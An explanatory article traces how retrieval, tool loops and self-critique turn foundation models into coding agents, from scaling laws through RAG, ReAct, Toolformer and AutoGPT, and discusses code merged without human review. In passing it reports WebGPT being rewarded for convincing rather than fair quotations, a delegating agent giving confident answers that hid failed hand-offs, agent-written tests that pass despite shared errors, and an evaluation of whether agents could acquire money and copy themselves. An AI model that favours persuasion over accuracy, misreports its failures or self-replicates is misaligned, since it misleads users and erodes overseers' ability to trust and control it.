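# How retrieval, scaffolding and self-critique turn foundation models into coding agents, and how reliable unreviewed code must be

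## What a foundation model lacks, and the three expected remedies

A coding agent is a computer program that changes other computer programs. It is built around a foundation model, a large neural network that produces text. Ordinary software supplies the model with files, executes the commands it produces and returns the results. Researchers proposed most of the ideas behind this software between 2020 and 2023, expecting that a few additions would make existing models far more capable. By early 2026 at least one company had agents writing code that no person read before it ran, so the code's reliability matters more than it did when programmers checked every line.

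The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which defines it as any model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, usually called weights). GPT-3 could perform many tasks passably from a plain-language description, although nobody had explicitly trained it for them.

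Developers first train a foundation model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in such a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In post-training, which follows, developers refine the model on selected examples or reward it for good answers.

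After that, the weights stay fixed. Everyone who uses the model runs the same network, and the computation spent on each use is called inference compute. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. Nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it copies the earlier exchange into each new prompt. The prompt must fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. In the transformer, the standard network design, the computation grows with the square of the window's length.

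### Why people expected gains from more compute

A model's loss is a score for how badly it predicts: the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a single formula to the results:

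L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because no predictor could foresee every next word. The term A/N^α is the penalty for a network of finite size, and B/D^β is the penalty for finite data and a finite number of training steps. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more.

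Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced errors in the constants first published to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early. Their own fit, to data reconstructed from a published plot, gives E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, those values predict a loss of 1.97, about 0.16 above the floor E. Each tenfold increase in compute, divided evenly between size and data, would cut that excess by roughly a third, to about 0.10 and then to about 0.07.

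Those are diminishing returns, but the formula still encouraged spending, because a larger budget could increase both N and D, and small runs indicated how larger ones would perform. The exponents α and β are also nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then hardly changes with the budget (Besiroglu and colleagues put it at about 20), so a recipe found on small models carries over to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their analysis against Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more than seven points above Gopher.

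*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits the original data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so an error that makes a program wrong may barely change it. A program that confuses the day with the month, for example, may differ from a correct one by only a token or two. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, above all from models that produce long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. They add that larger training runs still help and could use 125 times as much compute by 2030.

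### Knowledge, action and checking

Some weaknesses seemed unlikely to go away with more parameters (N) and training data (D). In *Augmented Language Models*, a survey largely from Meta, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) attributed false but plausible statements, arithmetic errors and the models' large size to one defect, which was their reliance on a single fixed set of weights and a limited context. Relevant facts that are missing from the context must be stored in the weights, which requires enormous scale.

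The knowledge a foundation model lacks for programming is usually mundane. A company's private code was probably never in the training data, and a file edited this morning certainly was not. The expected remedy was retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches relevant text from an outside store and places it in the prompt. *Current Limitations of Language Models* (2020) argued that scaling up was not sufficient by itself, since models with a retriever often outperformed larger models without one. Hoffmann and colleagues connected retrieval to their own formula, because it in effect raises the number of training tokens, by a factor of about ten in one system. Retrieval is therefore partly a substitute for scale, but no amount of earlier training can supply this morning's edit.

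A bare model also cannot act. It can produce a command but cannot run it, so it receives no result. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related "knowing-doing gap", in which a model may write a correct algorithm in Python but make mistakes when asked to carry it out step by step. Passing the code to an interpreter avoids this problem and takes less computation. Mialon and colleagues use "tool" for an external module, such as an interpreter, whose output goes into the model's context. They define acting as calling a tool that affects the world and observing the result.

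The scaffold, or harness, is the program that makes this possible. It builds the prompt, sends it to the model and looks for a tool call in the reply. If it finds one, it runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or cost. A model that chooses actions and receives their results in such a loop is an agent. The scaffold holds all the memory of earlier steps, because the model's weights don't change during the loop.

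A foundation model also lacks a way to check its work. It produces its answer one token at a time, and an early mistake stays in the context, where later text builds on it. Van Duijn and colleagues note that errors accumulate this way over several reasoning steps. The proposed remedy was self-critique, in which the scaffold calls the model again with a different prompt, asks for faults in the draft and then asks for a revision.

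The argument for self-critique was always weaker than the arguments for retrieval and tools, because self-critique adds no outside information. Van Duijn and colleagues ask why a model that can produce the better answer did not do so in the first place. They cite a reproduction in which self-critique did no better than a majority vote over several attempts. Training may also be more able to close this gap than the gaps that retrieval and tools address. When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 models with rewards for answers that a program could verify, the models began to re-examine their first approach within their own reasoning text without an outer loop to prompt them, so training provided part of what self-critique was meant to add.

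Cost was another reason to look beyond training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed such additions and found that adapting a model to them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people could afford this than could afford a new model. Some people initially believed that better scaffolds would come almost trivially and might even lead to artificial general intelligence, according to an undated introduction by AISafety.info, which publishes explanatory articles on AI safety. That had not happened when the introduction was published.

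### One bug, with and without the additions

An invented example shows what each addition contributes. A British firm sends its invoices from a small program. An employee files a bug report because an invoice due on 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, shows as overdue in mid-March. The function that decides whether an invoice is late calls a helper in another file to turn text into a date. The helper follows the American order, reading the first number as the month, whenever that gives a valid date. It therefore reads 03/04 as 4 March, but it reads 25/04 correctly as 25 April because 25 can't be a month. It misreads 132 dates a year, those whose day number is 12 or lower and differs from the month number. Because it gets all the others right, the bug can go unnoticed for years.

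A bare model that has only the bug report and the invoice function can't see the helper's rule, so it has to guess a plausible one. One likely patch swaps the day and the month after the helper has returned its date. This fixes 3 April but breaks 25 April, which now has a month number of 25. The model's explanation of this patch may read just as well as an explanation of a correct one.

With retrieval, a search program looks up the helper's name in the repository (the project's store of code) and adds the file it finds to the prompt. The prompt now contains the cause of the fault, so the model can patch the helper itself to read the day first.

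A tool loop lets the agent check a plausible answer by running code. The agent writes a small test for 03/04/2026 and runs it. The test fails, which supports the diagnosis. The agent edits the helper and runs the test again, along with the project's other tests, and everything passes. If it had tried the swap instead, a test with 25 April would have failed, and the error message would have gone into the next prompt.

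The patch is still wrong, because another part of the program uses the same helper to import payments from an American bank, whose dates put the month first. The project has no test for that import. Self-critique, in which the scaffold gives the model the finished patch and asks it to find faults, might catch the error. A good critique would mention the bank import and propose a setting for the date order. But the model might also approve the patch, since the same weights produced the mistake, and it can take the bank import into account only if a search has brought that file into the context.

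### Code that nobody reads

Ordinarily, a colleague reads the patch before it joins the main code, and someone who remembers the American bank would stop it there. In unsupervised code generation, a model writes code that is merged or run without a person reading it first. The term is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a family of training methods. Unsupervised code generation is already in use at the software company StrongDM, where one team's rules, set out by McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Willison (2026), an outsider who saw a demonstration, wrote in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that no human even looks at the team's code.

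If no one reads the code, an error that passes the automatic checks takes effect. The bank import would record a payment of 4 March as 3 April, with no error message, until an accountant questioned the totals. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of an agent's patches are faulty, that 30% of the faulty ones pass the tests, and that a reader misses 40% of those. Then 1.2% of all patches are faulty and reach users. Without the reader, the figure is 3%. To get back to 1.2%, either the share of patches that are faulty must fall from 10% to 4%, or the share of faulty patches that pass the tests must fall from 30% to 12%. The more errors the reader caught, the larger the reduction needed.

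The sum also assumes that the tests stay as good as they were, but at StrongDM agents also write the tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that no human wrote the test that validated the code or built the replica the test ran against, whereas existing legal frameworks assume that somebody looked at the work. Tests written this way can also miss errors, because an agent that misreads 03/04 as 4 March when it writes the function may well do the same when it writes the test, and the test will then pass.

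## Retrieval of documents and code (from 2020)

Retrieval helps a model only if the search program picks the right few passages out of thousands or millions. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system joins two neural networks, a retriever that finds passages and a generator that writes the answer. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each for the retriever to search.

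### From a question to an answer

Before any question arrives, an encoder (a neural network) converts each passage z into an embedding d(z), a list of several hundred numbers. A second encoder converts the question x into a list q(x) of the same length. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This sum, the inner product, tends to be large when the passage answers the question, because the encoders were trained to make it large in those cases.

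Scoring all 21 million passages for every question would be slow. The retriever therefore uses an index that links each embedding to others near it, and it follows those links towards higher scores. This nearest-neighbour search is approximate, so it can miss a good passage, but it examines only a small part of the store. The retriever then turns the scores of the best passages into probabilities:

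p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x))

The generator reads the question together with each retrieved passage in turn, and for each one it gives a probability p(y|x,z) to a possible answer y. The system weights these probabilities by the retriever's confidence in each passage and adds them:

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Suppose the firm with the invoice bug asks which number its date helper reads first. The retriever finds the helper's code, which reads the month first, and a page from an old manual, which says the day comes first. Their inner products with the question are 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, the code gets a probability of 0.73 and the manual 0.27. The generator gives the answer "month" a probability of 0.9 when it reads the code and 0.2 when it reads the manual. The total for "month" is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 0.71, which leaves 0.29 for "day". If the two inner products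 were swapped, "month" would fall to 0.39 and the system would answer "day", even though the generator's probabilities for each passage would be unchanged.

Lewis and colleagues trained the system on questions and answers alone, without labels for the passages it should find. Training raises p(y|x) for the correct answer, which it can do by giving more weight to passages that make that answer likely. But the retriever's encoders came from an earlier system that had been trained with such labels. Lewis and colleagues left the passage encoder unchanged because changing it would have required embedding the whole store again.

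Under the formula above, a single passage accounts for the whole answer. A variant called RAG-Token averages the passages' predictions separately for each token, so it can combine facts from several passages. Suppose an answer has two parts, and there are two equally weighted passages. One gives the first part a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The answer's probability is 0.09 under the original formula and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, under RAG-Token. RAG-Token did better at writing quiz clues, which often contain two separate facts.

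Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly. RAG scored 44.5%. T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 34.5%, or 36.6% with extra training aimed at facts. RAG had only 626 million trainable parameters, but it stored another 15.3 billion numbers in an index outside the network. The generator could also draw on its own weights, and it was still right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

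Because the facts are in the store, an operator can update them without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues asked RAG about 82 offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with a 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 index. With the outdated 2016 index, it named only 4% of the 2018 leaders.

### RETRO and the case for replacing parameters

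RAG used retrieval to answer questions. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind applied it to next-token prediction. Their model, RETRO, searches its store of text again after every 64 tokens.

RETRO splits a text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks. It embeds each chunk with a fixed encoder and finds the chunks in the store with the closest embeddings. It fetches each neighbour together with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document, which may indicate how the new text continues. The model uses the neighbours of one chunk to help predict the next, because it can't look up neighbours for a chunk it has not yet written.

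RAG joined the passage to the question. In RETRO, a small separate network encodes the neighbours, and some layers of the main network use its output through cross-attention. At each position in the text, these layers compute a matching score for every retrieved token, turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and add a weighted average of the retrieved information to their own working state. The computation grows in proportion to the amount of retrieved text, whereas in an ordinary prompt it would grow with the square of the total length. *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023), a study that rebuilt the model, gives this as the reason RETRO encodes each neighbour separately.

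RETRO gave the strongest early evidence that a store of text can replace parameters. In its tests, it retrieved from a store of 1.75 trillion tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues compared a version with 7.5 billion parameters against Jurassic-1, with 178 billion, and Gopher, with 280 billion. RETRO predicted the text better than either on most of the test sets in the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code. They estimated that retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times as large, and the gain did not shrink as they scaled from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. They could also add retrieval to a finished model by training less than 10% of its weights on 3% as many sequences as the original training used.

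Some of RETRO's gain came from copying, because test passages often appear elsewhere on the web and RETRO could look them up. On Wikitext103, a test made of Wikipedia articles, retrieval from the full store cut perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 22.96 to 3.92. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of that drop to overlap between the test and the store. When they looked only at chunks that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest text in the training data, retrieval still helped, but by less.

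RETRO's advantage over larger models was also narrower than the headline comparison suggests. It did no better than its 7-billion-parameter baseline on a set of mathematics problems or on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, probably because the passages it retrieved were not useful. On Natural Questions it scored 45.5%, one point above the much smaller RAG but well below the best system in the comparison, which scored 54.7%. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that RETRO relied too little on the retrieved text when answering questions.

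### Larger stores

RETRO used a private datastore and an unusual architecture. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built a public store of 1.4 trillion tokens and used it with ordinary models, placing the three best passages in the prompt. Retrieval helped Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, much more on factual tests than on MMLU, where many questions require reasoning. Its score rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions, but only from 45.8% to 49.3% on MMLU. With retrieval, it beat Llama-2 13B on both factual tests but not on MMLU.

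Building a store takes much less compute than training on the same text. The encoder that Shao and colleagues used has 177 million parameters and makes a single forward pass over each token, which takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training does. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and training a 7-billion-parameter model on them takes roughly 120 times as much. Shao and colleagues found that models with retrieval did better at equal training compute. Their comparison omits the compute needed to use the models, which retrieval increases because every retrieved passage makes the prompt longer.

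Retrieval can improve a model's answers even when the store contains only text from the model's own training. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, using models trained at five compute budgets. They fitted a curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much training compute each model would have needed to match its score with retrieval. On average, this was 4.9 times the compute actually used. The factor peaked at 7.2 for the second-smallest budget and fell to 2.9 for the largest, where retrieval raised the score from 76.3% to 81.9%. The gains on MMLU remained after retrieved documents that overlapped with the test questions were removed, so training had evidently left much of the useful information in the data unlearned.

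The falling factor seems to conflict with RETRO's constant gain. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Fang and colleagues measured exam scores and the RETRO study measured text prediction, but the falling factor gives a reason to doubt that RETRO's result extends to much larger models. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a follow-up, trains matched models from scratch at several sizes and compares stores of new text with stores of text the models have already seen. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such evidence, notes that larger models can need less factual help yet make better use of what they retrieve. It also warns against reading these factors as savings in money, since they leave out the costs of indexing, storing and searching the data and of processing longer prompts.

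### How retrieval fails

The simplest failure is to leave out a useful passage. Shao and colleagues had their retriever collect 500 passages per question, then used the answer key to pick the best three. This procedure is unrealistic, but it beat a trained ranking model by a clear margin, so useful passages were often among the 500 but did not reach the top three.

A model may also use a false passage, because embeddings measure similarity of content and a false passage can resemble a question as closely as a true one. The out-of-date manual in the invoice example is about dates and mentions the right function, so its embedding may be close to the question's.

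Retrieval doesn't help if the model ignores the retrieved text. In preliminary experiments on story writing, Lewis and colleagues saw the retriever "collapse" and fetch the same documents whatever the input, and the generator learned to ignore them. Fang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Moving from a model with 6.4 billion parameters to one with 12.6 billion changed 39.7% of answers on MMLU, while adding retrieval changed only 28.1%. They infer that when retrieval fails to help, the model has more often ignored the extra text than been misled by it.

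Fetching more text to avoid missing something relevant makes this problem worse. RETRO's predictions improved with up to 40 retrieved neighbours and got worse with more. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes the general effect, which practitioners call context rot, in which accuracy falls as irrelevant material builds up in the context window, even when everything fits.

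### Searching a code repository

The first retrieval systems for code treated a repository much like Wikipedia, cutting the files into chunks, embedding them and fetching those most similar to the request. The retrieval baseline on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, also chose files before the model began work, but it chose them by keyword. Many coding agents now search for themselves, much as WebGPT did on the web in 2021. They run grep, a standard command that lists every line containing a given string, then open the matching files and search again. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues name Cursor as a product built around an index, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI as products that search on demand.

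Text search suits code because programs refer to things by exact names. In the invoice program, a search for the helper's name lists every place that calls it, including the bank import that the first patch broke. An embedding search for "invoice wrongly overdue" might miss that file because it is about incoming payments. An embedding index can also cut a function in half when it divides a file into chunks. But text search requires the agent to know or guess the right string, and in a large repository a common word may return thousands of lines.

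Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared an agent that had a prebuilt index with one that didn't, using 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. The first agent could query the index any number of times, read files and list the repository's structure. In the second, a main model planned the work and could delegate searching to a sub-agent, which used text search and file reading and returned only a summary. A model from another developer graded the answers, and its grades matched the majority view of three human engineers on 84% of a sample of 800 answers. Overall, the agent with the index answered 65.2% correctly and the delegating agent 46.2%.

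| Model | Correct with index | Correct with delegated search | Cost per correct answer, index | Cost per correct answer, delegated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.4% | 42.8% | $0.21 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 44.2% | $1.05 | $1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 39.7% | $0.18 | $0.86 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 58.2% | $0.01 | $0.29 |

Much of the difference comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 19 points to about 9. It was the best of the four models with an index and the worst with delegated search, which suggests a poor fit between the model and this scaffold as much as a weakness of text search. None of the four was a leading model when the study appeared in August 2026.

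Delegation did more visible harm than searching. In 414 of the second agent's 990 outright failures, the planner and the sub-agent failed to pass on or use a result. If all 414 had succeeded, its outright failure rate would have dropped from 34% to 20%, slightly below the 22% of the agent with the index. In 91% of these cases the agent still gave a fluent, confident answer, so the output didn't reveal the breakdown. For the agent with the index, 54% of failures were searches that never found the right code.

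Other comparisons favor agents that search for themselves. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite SWE-Explore, which found that such agents were better than classical retrieval at locating the lines a patch must change. They also cite *Is Grep All You Need?*, which found that text search matched or beat embeddings inside agents, although the agents were searching past conversations rather than code. In both studies a single agent did the searching, so no information could be lost in a hand-off.

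An index and text search can also work together. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tests an index that combines embeddings, keywords and a map of which functions call which. It switches the index on and off inside one agent and changes nothing else, so the effect of the search method is not confused with that of the scaffold. It concludes only that the index adds something beyond competent text search and, at the least, does not make the agent worse.

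The way search results are presented to an agent also matters. *RepoNav* (2026) compared two versions of an agent with the same index, model and budget on 560 tasks of finding the relevant code. One version received loose snippets, while the other received the same kind of results organised by file, so that it could navigate from them. The second version did better, which *RepoNav* attributes to the organisation of the results because the underlying search was identical.

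*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) found that the best single retrieval method for coding agents depended on the kind of query and the measure. Simply merging several rankings beat the best single method on three kinds of query. The benchmark also includes requests for which no file in the repository is relevant. Returning nothing when similarity scores were low did worse than always returning a ranking, at every cut-off tested. An agent that relies on such scores will therefore receive plausible files even when none are relevant.

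A third option, which Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues did not test, is to skip the search and put the whole repository into the context window. Their smallest repositories have about 13,000 lines, or roughly 130,000 tokens at ten tokens a line. That is less than the index-equipped Gemini agents read in total per question. Their largest has 861,000 lines and would need several million tokens. The option may therefore be practical for small projects, but context rot is a reason to doubt that it would be more accurate.

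The conditions of that comparison favour an index, because the agents only had to read fixed copies of repositories. When an agent repairs code, it changes the files it is searching, and so do the people and other agents working on the same project. Updating an index costs little (embedding all 15 repositories cost less than a dollar), but someone has to build and monitor the software that detects each change. If that software falls behind, the agent may retrieve a version of the date helper that it replaced ten minutes earlier, whereas text search reads the current files.

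## Tools and action loops (2021 to 2023)

When an agent searches a repository itself, it writes commands and a scaffold runs them. Early agents used versions of this loop on web pages, text games and simulated shops rather than repositories.

### A web browser made of text

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based browser. At each step, a program sent the model a summary of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page. The model had to reply with one of ten commands, such as a search, a click on a numbered link, a scroll, or "Quote" followed by a passage to save. The program carried out the command, wrote a new summary and started again with an empty context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. When the model issued the command to stop, or reached a limit, it wrote an answer from the question and the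 saved quotations.

GPT-3 could not do this without further training, because its training data did not include the command format. Nakano and colleagues therefore recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to predict each person's next command, which was still next-token prediction on a new kind of text. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of the model's answers and used them to train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

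Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred the system's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Imitation alone should not push the first figure above 50%, so Nakano and colleagues attribute the result to the preference data. Extra inference compute also helped, as judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. But the training rewarded quotations that convinced the judges, whether or not they represented the evidence fairly, and the system sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages.

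The list of commands also worked as a safety limit. The model could follow links but not fill in forms, so it could not edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit.

### Reasoning between actions

WebGPT's demonstrations recorded people's actions but not their reasons. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) added the reasons, and their main experiments involved no training. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with one to six worked examples in which a person had written thoughts among the actions.

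In their notation, the agent's context at step t is the record of all observations o and actions a so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The model assigns a probability π(a_t | c_t) to each possible next action a_t, given the context c_t. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A, the commands, to A ∪ L, where L is all text. An action from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is added to the context, which changes the probabilities of later actions.

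A trace in this style for the invoice bug might look like this:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice is due on 3 April but shows as overdue in March. I need to see how the program decides. | Open the invoice function | It passes the text 03/04/2026 to a helper, `read_date` |
| 2 | The helper may misread the text. | Open `read_date` | It reads the first number as the month whenever that gives a valid date |
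| 3 | Then 03/04 would become 4 March. I can check. | Run `read_date` on 03/04/2026 | 4 March 2026 |
| 4 | That is the fault. Other code may rely on the helper, so I should look before changing it. | Search for `read_date` | Two callers: the invoice function and the import from an American bank |
| 5 | The bank does put the month first. I will add a setting for the date order and use day-first only for invoices. | Edit both files and run the tests | All tests pass |

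The thought in row 4 protects the bank import, but the loop does not guarantee that the model will produce it. If the model had edited the helper right after row 3, the tests would still have passed.

To measure what the thoughts contributed, Yao and colleagues removed them from the worked examples. In two of their four tests, they also tried keeping the thoughts and removing the actions.

| Test | Actions only | Thoughts only | ReAct |
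|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia passages) | 25.7% | 29.4% | 27.4% |
| Fever (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 58.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game, best of six prompts) | 45% | not tested | 71% |
| WebShop (buying a specified product in a simulated shop) | 30.1% | not tested | 40.0% |

Thoughts helped in all four tests, and most in the two that required long sequences of actions. On HotpotQA, however, a model with a search tool did slightly worse than one reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues read 200 transcripts and found that the model had invented a fact or a step in 56% of its failures when reasoning from memory, and in none of its failures with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including a frequent pattern of repeating earlier thoughts and actions in a loop. In another 23%, the search returned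 nothing useful. The HotpotQA score rose to 35.1% when the system fell back on a majority vote of reasoning-only answers whenever ReAct ran out of steps, but a system trained for the task scored 67.5%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation for its gains. It varied the prompts and concluded that success on tasks such as ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problem, not from alternating thought and action or from the content of the thoughts. Changes as small as a synonym in the examples could hurt performance. The objection has some force, because Yao and colleagues chose their ALFWorld examples separately for each type of task. It applies less to the loop of action and observation, which remains in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*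 (2026), for example, still describes the pattern in ReAct's terms.

The largest model could run the ReAct loop from prompting alone, but training made smaller models better at it. On HotpotQA, prompted ReAct was the worst of four methods for the versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. Training on 3,000 successful transcripts made it the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the 62-billion-parameter model under every prompting method.

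### Learning where a tool call helps

ReAct still needed a person to write examples for each kind of task. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to decide for itself when to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator or a question-answering system.

GPT-J first inserted a large number of possible tool calls into ordinary web text, following a few handwritten examples. A program ran each call and collected the result. Schick and colleagues then measured the model's loss on the words after the call, once with the call and its result in view (L⁺) and once without the result (L⁻, the lower of the losses with no call and with the bare call). They kept a call only if it reduced the loss by at least a threshold τ:

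L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

One example from Schick and colleagues is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 unaided and 0.60 with the calculator's result. Its loss on that token falls by ln(0.60/0.02), or 3.4. The first token after the call carries a third of the total weight, so if the other tokens don't change, the weighted loss falls by 1.13 and the call passes a threshold of 1. Schick and colleagues trained GPT-J on text containing the calls that passed. When the trained model produces a call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

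This method needs no human labels, but it rewards any tool call that makes text easier to predict. A sensible calendar lookup just before a date scored 2.11, but a pointless Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" still scored 0.92. Useful calls were also rare for some tools. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand for the calculator.

Toolformer scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, against 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large. With its tools switched off it scored 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. On questions about dates, such as which weekday it was 30 days ago, Toolformer scored 27.3% and GPT-3 scored 0.8%. Search helped less. Toolformer answered 17.7% of Natural Questions, below GPT-3's 22.6%, which Schick and colleagues attribute to a crude search engine and the model's inability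 to rephrase failed queries. The software allowed only one call per text, and the training data had no examples of one tool's output used as another's input. Toolformer could therefore have looked up today's date for the invoice program, but not opened the helper, run it and then searched for its callers.

### AutoGPT's promise and its failures

About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue any goal a user typed in. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, advertised that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set" and warned that the development version was often broken.

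In AutoGPT, the model split the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them by browsing the web and handling files. At each step, according to New Atlas' *The insane promise*, it produced thoughts, a reason for them, an updated plan, criticism of its own work and a proposed action. The user could approve each action or switch approval off. *Prompting Frameworks for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, adds that AutoGPT assessed its progress towards the goal on every cycle and had both short-term and long-term memory. The long-term memory stored earlier results, which the program could search and copy back into the prompt. As described, AutoGPT already had retrieval, tools and self-critique.

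AutoGPT and a similar program drew excitement within weeks of their release, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* One social media user, quoted by the blog Learning Ecosystems, compared AutoGPT to giving GPT models "a memory and a body". Another user announced that AutoGPT had built a whole website, but New Atlas found that the site was a contact form on a coloured background.

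AutoGPT often attempted the same subtask repeatedly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited context window, since steps that no longer fitted in the prompt could not influence the next action. The memory store should have helped, but iiab.live's *Auto GPT*, a copy of an encyclopedia article from May 2023, describes a program that usually could not reuse what it had done. It would write software for later use and then never run it. *AutoGen* (2023) also reports trouble getting AutoGPT to follow the rules of a set of browser tasks, although it was presenting a rival framework.

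Most of this evidence is anecdotal. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (summer 2023), Yang, Yue and He complained of a lack of benchmarks and tested AutoGPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld. The agents did significantly better when a smaller model trained on the task gave them suggestions.

ARC Evals, a group now called METR that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, ran a stricter test. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to test whether such agents could acquire money and computers and copy themselves. They aimed to match the performance of public programs such as AutoGPT. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to fine-tuning a language model on a rented server. Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded, all on the four easiest tasks,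 and 3 partly succeeded.

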